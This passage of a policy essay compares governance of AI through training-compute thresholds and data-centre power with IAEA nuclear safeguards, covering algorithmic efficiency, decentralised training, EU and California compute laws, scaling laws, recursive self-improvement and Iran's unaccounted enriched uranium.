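The power needed to reach a fixed level of capability is falling for two reasons. First, chips use less energy per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Second, algorithms are becoming more efficient, so developers need fewer operations. The rate of algorithmic improvement is much harder to estimate.

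Some researchers fit a statistical model to data on many AI models, relating their performance to their training compute and release date. Anson Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one scale, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year. Others choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this second method and gives the figure in its title, though the result depends on how much weight its author assigned to each level.

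Both methods rely on few data points, and companies often keep their training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that one comparison reflected a monthly trend, training efficiency would improve 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

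Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, may account for part of the measured progress, although some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation is therefore relevant to estimating how little compute others would need to match an existing capability, but it is a poor guide to what a developer would need to reach a new one.

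### Whether the gains depend on scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests this assumption. It describes the saving from a new method by a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to perform as well as the old method with compute C. If f is always 3, every developer can cut compute to a third, but if f grows with C, the largest developers save the largest proportion.

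The researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformers improved faster as compute increased, so the gap widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

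Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 352. Better balancing model size and training data, which also matters more at scale, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For small training runs, it is less than 100-fold over the same period.

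Most of the measured progress may have come from scaling up the transformer, with few new inventions. A series of growing transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly growth in efficiency when compared with an ordinary transformer. Developers who already use transformers cannot gain from switching to them again, so the compute needed for today's capabilities will keep falling only if researchers find new methods or better data. Gundlach and colleagues also infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, restricting the largest training runs would also delay when smaller runs can match them.

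Ho takes this evidence seriously but points out that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, from experiments far smaller than a commercial training run. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which are trained further to work through a problem before answering. Ho adds that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

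*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the emphasis on data, though again with a small-scale experiment. Patel and Han combined published training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year. They did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Some of the methods they did test may pay off only in larger runs.

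*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, a cap on compute might redirect research towards methods that work well at small scale, which would shorten the delay that Gundlach and colleagues expect.

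Estimates based on released models probably matter more for oversight than the small experiments, because they reflect what developers have achieved. But they are also the noisiest evidence, and they only partly capture the gains from reasoning and other late-stage training. A severalfold improvement each year is likely, but nobody can yet say whether it is closer to threefold or tenfold.

### From 946 megawatts to 19

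The following calculation is an illustration of how the two rates combine. Suppose a training run needs power P₀ today, algorithms improve by a factor a each year, and chips do h times as much work per unit of energy. After t years, a run of the same length that reaches the same capability needs

P(t) = P₀ ÷ (a × h)^t

With a = 3 and h = 1.4, the power falls 4.2-fold a year. In about 2.7 years it falls fiftyfold, which is roughly the ratio between a diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant. A capability that now takes all 946 MW of Colossus 2 would then take about 19 MW. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of a, keeping h at 1.4.

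| Estimate of algorithmic improvement | Factor per year | Power needed after one year | Time for a fiftyfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | 1 | 676 MW | 11.6 years |
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57 | 430 MW | 5.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 | 322 MW | 3.6 years |
| Illustration above | 3 | 225 MW | 2.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 | 113 MW | 1.8 years |
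| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 68 MW | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted estimate | 60 | 11 MW | 0.9 years |

Only developers who buy the newest chips get the full benefit, because those with old chips gain from better algorithms but not from better hardware. But 946 MW is a high starting point. A fiftyfold fall from the roughly 100 MW that Poleg estimates for the largest known run would end at 2 MW.

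### One fall or many

The energy needed per unit of separative work once fell by this much in enrichment, but the separative work needed for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium stayed the same. In AI, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability is falling along with the energy per operation, and nobody knows where the decline will stop. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Oversight through compute would probably become unworkable well before that point.

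The transformer did not shrink any data centre, even though Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 352-fold efficiency gain at 2023 compute budgets, a larger jump than the one from diffusion to centrifuges. Developers used it to train models that nobody would have attempted with an LSTM, and the gain in small runs was much smaller. The transformer therefore helped companies with the most compute the most, whereas the centrifuge helped states that wanted only a little material, because it removed the minimum size of an enrichment plant.

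A centrifuge plant also gives off far less heat per square metre than a diffusion plant, whereas AI data centres are packing more power into the same space. A developer who needs a fiftieth of the power needs fewer racks of chips, but each rack still runs hot. A 19 MW site would probably still look like a data centre to someone who examined it closely, but it would be hard to pick out from the many ordinary data centres of similar size.

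A gradual fall gives governments some warning, which the centrifuge did not. If new capabilities keep appearing first at the largest sites, officials can test the models there and estimate how long others will need to catch up. At the illustrative rates, a run that needs 946 MW now would need less than 100 MW after about a year and a half, or after about ten months using Ho's best guess. There would be no such delay for a run that needs only 100 MW to begin with.

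Whether the relevant sites are growing or shrinking depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from having the best model, as in a military race between leading states, the relevant sites are large and growing. They are shrinking if any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, such as one that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons pose this second kind of danger, because even an old, crude bomb is dangerous. The enrichment precedent is therefore a better warning about AI capabilities that are dangerous in themselves than about those that matter because a rival lacks them.

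### Training across many sites

Governments that look for large sites also assume that training happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to spread training across sites. A large company can link several of its own data centres, or many volunteers and small firms can pool their chips over the internet.

Large companies already split training runs across data centres. Google, for example, trained some of its Gemini models this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) considers a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, which would let a company draw on several regional power grids. Each site would still use hundreds of megawatts and so remain visible, but an observer would have more trouble telling that they were all working on the same model.

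Training runs over the internet are much smaller than those in data centres. The main obstacle to larger runs is communication, because computers that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. With the simplest method and a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant work alone for many steps before sharing a compressed update. They make such training practical but less efficient, and efficiency falls further as the number of participants grows.

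Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (late December 2025) reports that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as Grok 4. The largest active network had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. It was then training a model with 72 billion weights, and Own Your Mind's *Training Without a Data Centre*, a podcast page, reports that the run finished.

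These runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up with the frontier in five to six years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small firms would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is comparable to the training runs of GPT-4's generation.

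Matching a fixed level of capability is easier than catching up with the leaders. If training runs over the internet keep growing twentyfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 1.7 years, before allowing for the inefficiency of training this way. Projects that now lag far behind could therefore reach the capabilities of late 2025 while still trailing the leaders by a wide margin. Epoch AI accordingly expects such projects to limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres.

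### What would count as AI's centrifuge

Spreading a run over many sites rearranges existing hardware, whereas the centrifuge was a new machine. AI researchers have proposed several alternatives to the GPU. Optical processors calculate with light. Analog chips use continuous electrical quantities instead of ones and zeros. Neuromorphic chips use circuits that are modelled on neurons and consume energy mainly when they send a signal.

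To repeat the centrifuge's effect, such a machine would have to cut the power needed for a whole training site about fiftyfold. At full capacity, Colossus 2 performs about 2.3 trillion low-precision operations a second for each watt of IT power, so a replacement would need to perform about 116 trillion. A better processor alone would not be enough, because GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they used no power at all and nothing else changed, a site's demand would fall by a factor of 1.7. The new technology would also have to reduce the energy used by memory, networking and other equipment. Conventional chips are also improving, and at 40% a year they would achieve a fiftyfold gain in under twelve years.

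It would also have to work at scale and for training. Training adds up many tiny adjustments to the weights, and the noise in analog and optical devices can swamp them. Converting signals to and from digital form also takes energy. A device that runs a finished model efficiently may therefore be of little use for training one, just as a single centrifuge that separates isotopes in a laboratory is far from a working cascade.

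The centrifuge also freed many states from foreign suppliers. Most optical, analog and neuromorphic processors still come from semiconductor factories, but some designs can use older production methods, which more countries have. If one of these designs succeeded, it could weaken controls that depend on a few leading manufacturers. An efficient chip that only those manufacturers could make would shrink data centres but leave the supply controls intact.

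No such technology appears close to meeting all these conditions. The hardware Epoch AI lists at major sites consists of Nvidia GPUs and specialised digital chips from Google and Amazon. The Ascend chips made by China's Huawei are a partial alternative, but they are also digital. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ascend chips may reduce China's dependence on Nvidia, but they do not make a large data centre harder to see.

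## A bomb's worth of uranium and a legal limit on training compute

Finding a facility helps officials only if they know how much of its work should worry them. The IAEA plans its inspections around 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, while the European Union and California attach duties to AI models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. The uranium figure also involves a good deal of judgement, although it looks more like physics and less like guesswork than the compute figures do.

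The two numbers also measure different things. Uranium is a product that an inspector can weigh, whereas FLOP, like separative work units (SWU), measure the effort that went into making a product. Weapons-grade uranium takes 192 SWU per kilogram to make from natural uranium, so a stock containing 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,300 SWU. It would have taken the same amount in 1945.

### Why the figure is in kilograms

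A chain reaction keeps going only if enough neutrons hit other nuclei before they escape from the metal. Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape through its surface, and a bigger lump has less surface for its volume. Let k be the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. After n rounds of fission, N₀ neutrons have become

N = N₀ · k^n

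In a chain reaction, k is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in the current one. Starting from 100 neutrons, 50 rounds leave less than one if k is 0.9 and about 11,700 if k is 1.1. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k equals 1, roughly 50 kg for a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium.

The critical mass determines the order of magnitude of how much highly enriched uranium inspectors should worry about, since a gram is too little for a bomb and a tonne is more than anyone needs. It doesn't settle the exact amount, because weapon designers can use less than the critical mass and manufacturers lose some metal during production.

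In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb from it. The figure includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%, or 8 kg of plutonium.

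Inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity. At each facility, they want to be able to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity, whether gradually over an accounting period or all at once. The timing of their visits also depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, 1 to 3 weeks for fresh HEU compounds, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that if the agency halved the quantity for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

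### An eightfold dispute

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the IAEA's values "technically indefensible". They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and wanted the agency to cut the values about eightfold, to 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained only 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they calculated that a bomb with half as much would still have been devastating. They thought inspectors should assume a competent builder, since knowledge of bomb design had spread. They also argued for a figure well below one bomb's worth, because a state could take a little material from each of several plants.

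They illustrated the problem with a plant that processes 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg a year appears to stay behind in the equipment, and the operator can measure this residue only to within 10%. After five years the residue is 75 kg and the uncertainty 7.5 kg, close to the 8 kg that would seriously concern the agency. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the operator to shut down and clean out the plant.

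An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, conceded that sophisticated countries could make a bomb with less, but said that member states set the benchmarks. He estimated that lower benchmarks could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. The head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, replied to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews had found too little reason for a change once they considered costs. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, so assurance "is a continuum". Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could match skilled designers and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

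Mark's objection has some force for terrorists but less for states, which are the main concern of IAEA safeguards. The agency has kept its values despite the objection. The US Department of Energy uses a different value for plutonium, 4 kg, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about the adversary. The significant quantity therefore combines physics with a guess about the bomb-maker's skill and a limit on what governments will pay for. But physics limits the disagreement to about a factor of eight, which has not grown since 1995.

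### Where the 20% line comes from

The 25 kg figure applies only to uranium enriched to 20% or more. In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace the 20% boundary to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to supply other countries with fuel for research reactors without giving any of them enough for a bomb.

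Hafstad's memorandum put the lowest enrichment that could support a nuclear explosion, even with unlimited material, at about 5%, and treated 10% as safe in any quantity. For higher enrichments, it gave a rough formula for the minimum amount needed for a small bomb, which falls smoothly from 31 kg at 20% to about 2 kg for nearly pure uranium-235. There is no jump at 20%. Brown and Glaser conclude that officials chose 20% as a compromise, because research reactors would work nearly as well with 20% fuel as with weapons-grade uranium. The memorandum also proposed limiting how much 10–20% material any country could hold. The United States soon abandoned that limit on holdings and exported weapons-grade fuel from 1958, but the 20% line remained in place.

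The IAEA's rules change abruptly at 20% enrichment. Just below 20%, a significant quantity is about 375 kg of uranium, counting all isotopes. At 20% it is 125 kg, and the estimated time to make bomb parts drops from months to weeks. A state that enriches its uranium from 19.9% to 20.1% therefore makes inspection more urgent, even though the material has hardly changed.

The boundary has become more controversial because many planned small reactors would use HALEU, uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. In 2024 Kemp and four other specialists argued in *Science* that material above about 12% could make practical weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). They suggested keeping power-reactor fuel below 10% to 12%. In January 2025 the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration said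 the agency was finalising plans to commission a review from the National Academies, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

For decades a somewhat arbitrary enrichment line worked because ordinary reactor fuel was far below it and weapons material was far above it. *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025) calls this gap a happy accident that made uranium easier to govern. HALEU reactor fuel narrows the gap. AI never had much of a gap, because the models that need the most training compute are often the ones their developers most want to sell.

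### The compute thresholds in law

US President Joe Biden set an early compute threshold in an October 2023 executive order. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because officials thought such models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the thresholds in the European Union and California remain law.

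| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Cumulative training compute | The original training run and later modifications |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack | Report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
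| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models generally have until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have longer to comply.

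California's law applies to general-purpose models. Its compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must make disclosures, but the model is not banned and needs no licence. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the state sets no standard a model must meet before release. That may change, since Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown. His office announced next steps that November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A US Justice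 Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. In April 2026 Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The number of models above California's threshold is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is five times California's threshold.

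Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also considers a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The median forecast under that rule is 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a regulator to examine each one far more closely.

### A curve without a critical mass

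Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error falls as its developer uses more compute. These relationships are called scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for any compute budget C one can work out the best balance between weights and data. With that balance, the formula becomes approximately

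L = 1.69 + 0.155 × (C/10^25)^(−0.154)

The loss is about 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP, 1.80 at 10^26 and 1.77 at 10^27. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above 1.69. These values are extrapolated well beyond the runs in the study, and other researchers have since revised the constants, but the smooth shape is typical of scaling laws. The curve has no threshold like critical mass (k = 1), below which a lump of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction. A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP is only slightly worse than one trained with slightly more.

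The formula also describes one training method, and methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is within the range of current estimates. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after t years, where

3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

A developer could then reproduce today's model with a tenth of the compute set by California's threshold, which is the same amount as Europe's threshold. After another 2.1 years, it would need only a tenth of Europe's threshold.

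To keep catching the same capability, regulators would have to cut the threshold to a third of its value every year. But the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so to catch only the leading models, they would have to raise it fivefold. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.1 × 10^25 under the first approach and 2.5 × 10^27 under the second, a 225-fold difference. A legislature therefore has to decide whether it is worried about particular capabilities or about the frontier before it can tell whether a threshold is out of date. The IAEA has never faced this choice, because better centrifuges do not change how much uranium a bomb needs.

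### Capability that a count of pretraining misses

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take nearly all the compute in a training run. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. As training makes successful attempts more likely, the model learns to check its steps and try another approach when one fails.

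The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early public example in January 2025. It had pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's weights for each token. By the six-operations rule, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, using about 4% as much chip time as pretraining. This raised the model's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%, while barely changing the total compute that a regulator would measure.

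California's law explicitly counts the extra operations, but this closes only part of this gap. The law treats every operation alike, though one used for reinforcement learning may improve some skills far more than one used for pretraining. That difference could also reverse as developers expand the reinforcement learning stage. Two models with the same total may therefore have very different abilities.

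Developers and users can get still more from a finished model by running it for longer. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each competition problem many times and took the most common answer, the score rose to about 87%. This extra work is inference, so it does not count as training compute, and it can be tiny by comparison. For a model with 100 billion weights that needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 300,000 of the training compute.

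Bomb design similarly affects how much uranium a bomb needs. A skilled designer needs less than a beginner, about a third as much in Cochran and Paine's estimates for a small bomb. Inspectors can allow for that by choosing a cautious figure and keeping it. Nobody knows how much more capability developers will be able to get from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so a legislature has no comparable figure to choose.

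### Using the threshold as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler propose using them as an initial filter to select the models that deserve closer attention. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can roughly check the developer's figure if they know how many chips it used and for how long. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler would then have evaluators test the selected models, and base precautions on the results rather than on the compute total. They expect governments to revise the threshold as technology changes.

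On this view, a compute threshold does not need to rest on a physical fact like critical mass. Tax authorities audit large companies more often than small ones without believing that fraud begins at a certain turnover. Pellaud's reply shows that the significant quantity is also partly an administrative tool, which the agency uses to allocate a limited number of inspections.

A filter does have to be updated, however. The IAEA's figures for uranium, 25 kg and 75 kg, have lasted more than four decades. They were already in use in 1980, according to a glossary from that year that Moore cites. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold a year, a threshold that was exactly right when it became law would be eight times too high in less than two years, which is the same gap that Cochran and Paine complained about.

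The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add other indicators without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and member governments had asked for one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the definitions in California's law as subject to annual updating.

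Missing a dangerous model is worse than regulating a harmless one, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold may not be tested at all, while the developer of a harmless model above it only does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Raising the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable would leave more potentially dangerous models below it.

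A compute threshold can still work as a filter if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models and evaluators test those models properly, because officials then have some time before smaller models catch up. Officials can also add lower thresholds for special cases, as Biden's order did for biology. The filter is least useful when a small developer discovers a dangerous capability that large developers have missed.

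### Abilities that appear suddenly

A model's abilities may not improve smoothly even when its loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match test, for example, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, improvement was usually gradual.

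This explanation is reassuring about forecasting but less so about danger, because some harmful projects also give no credit for partial success. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and a model completes each step correctly with probability p. Its chance of finishing is

P = p^50

At p = 0.90 the chance is about 0.5%, and at p = 0.99 it is about 61%. A modest improvement at each step turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. In real projects, people can notice and correct mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt, but long tasks can still go from impractical to practical quite quickly.

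AI may have important thresholds, where a model below one cannot guide a novice through a dangerous procedure and a model above it can. Testing might locate such a threshold, but a FLOP count cannot do so reliably, because the training compute needed to reach it depends on data, reinforcement learning, inference and the user's skill, and falls as algorithms improve. This is a good reason to test models during training and again after later improvements, but it gives only weak support to any particular compute limit in a statute.

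### A lead that could become decisive

Horowitz and Kahn object that AI is not all-or-nothing in the way the bomb is. Their objection is about what the technology is worth to a state. In AI Frontiers, they cite the June 2025 strikes on Natanz and Fordow as evidence of how much weight governments give to a first bomb. In most military and commercial uses of AI, by contrast, a country with last year's models still gets most of the benefit.

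They make an exception for superintelligence. The usual argument for it begins with AI systems that do AI research. If their discoveries produce better AI researchers, which make further discoveries, progress could accelerate without more people or chips. Eth and Davidson give a condition for this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1. It slows if r is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve.

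This condition resembles the critical mass much more closely than any compute threshold does. In both cases a process either feeds on itself or dies down, depending on whether a ratio exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson think the evidence makes acceleration plausible, but their estimates of r are very uncertain, and research may still have to wait for large experiments on scarce chips. Even with rapid acceleration, a lead would be decisive only if the leader turned better software into military or economic power before rivals copied the methods, stole the weights or made the same discoveries.

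If all this happened, having the most advanced AI could matter as much as having the bomb once did, and the objection from continuity would be much weaker for the leading states. It would still hold for other developers, because the advantage would come from being ahead rather than from having the technology at all. For models well short of that point, no quantity of compute separates safe from dangerous, as the objection holds, and a government would be mistaken to treat 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as equivalent to the 25 kg threshold for uranium. But the objection does not rule out using those numbers to decide whom to test.

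Officials also could not tell from a FLOP threshold when r had passed 1, because r depends on how much of their research companies have automated and how much each discovery helps with the next. They would need information from inside the companies, such as how much of the research AI systems carry out and how quickly that work reduces the compute needed for the next model.

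## Iran's missing uranium: material that keeps and computing time that does not

FLOP and SWU both measure work, and anyone who wants to limit that work needs to know how much of its output lasts. Iran is the most pressing current case for uranium. Israel and the United States wrecked its known enrichment plants in June 2025, but the uranium those plants had already enriched may have survived, and in December 2026 inspectors still do not know where it is. Part of the appeal of controlling AI chips is that nobody can stockpile computing time this way, although developers can keep what they make with it.

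### What inspectors last knew

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth, and agreed to an inspection. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began its attacks that day. The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) gives an outside estimate of the centrifuge losses.

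The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iranian information and the plants' operating records. That amount would contain only about a fifth of a significant quantity, so until the war inspectors knew the size of the 60% stock to within much less than one bomb's worth.

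Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (Liechtenstein, 2025). He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon, and Iran denies seeking one. His figure is consistent with the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, since 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235.

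The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Iran did let inspectors into most of its undamaged facilities at least once before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

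In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency asked to check the stock there, and Iran refused. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, repairing damage or blocking the entrance, and the agency cannot tell which from images alone.

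The agency reported in November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is inside the tunnel complex. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and that it suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

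Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Grossi has dismissed the argument that a war zone is too dangerous for inspectors, pointing out that they kept working in Ukraine. But his argument does not address Iran's other worry, that an attacker could use what it tells inspectors about the uranium's location.

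The uranium is also central to negotiations with Washington, which insisted in June that Iran hand it over, according to Space War's *Enriched uranium key issue in Iran talks, no deal yet*. In early November, Iran ruled out sending it abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief again rejected inspections while the country is under threat of attack and the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

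### Why the stock matters more than the plants

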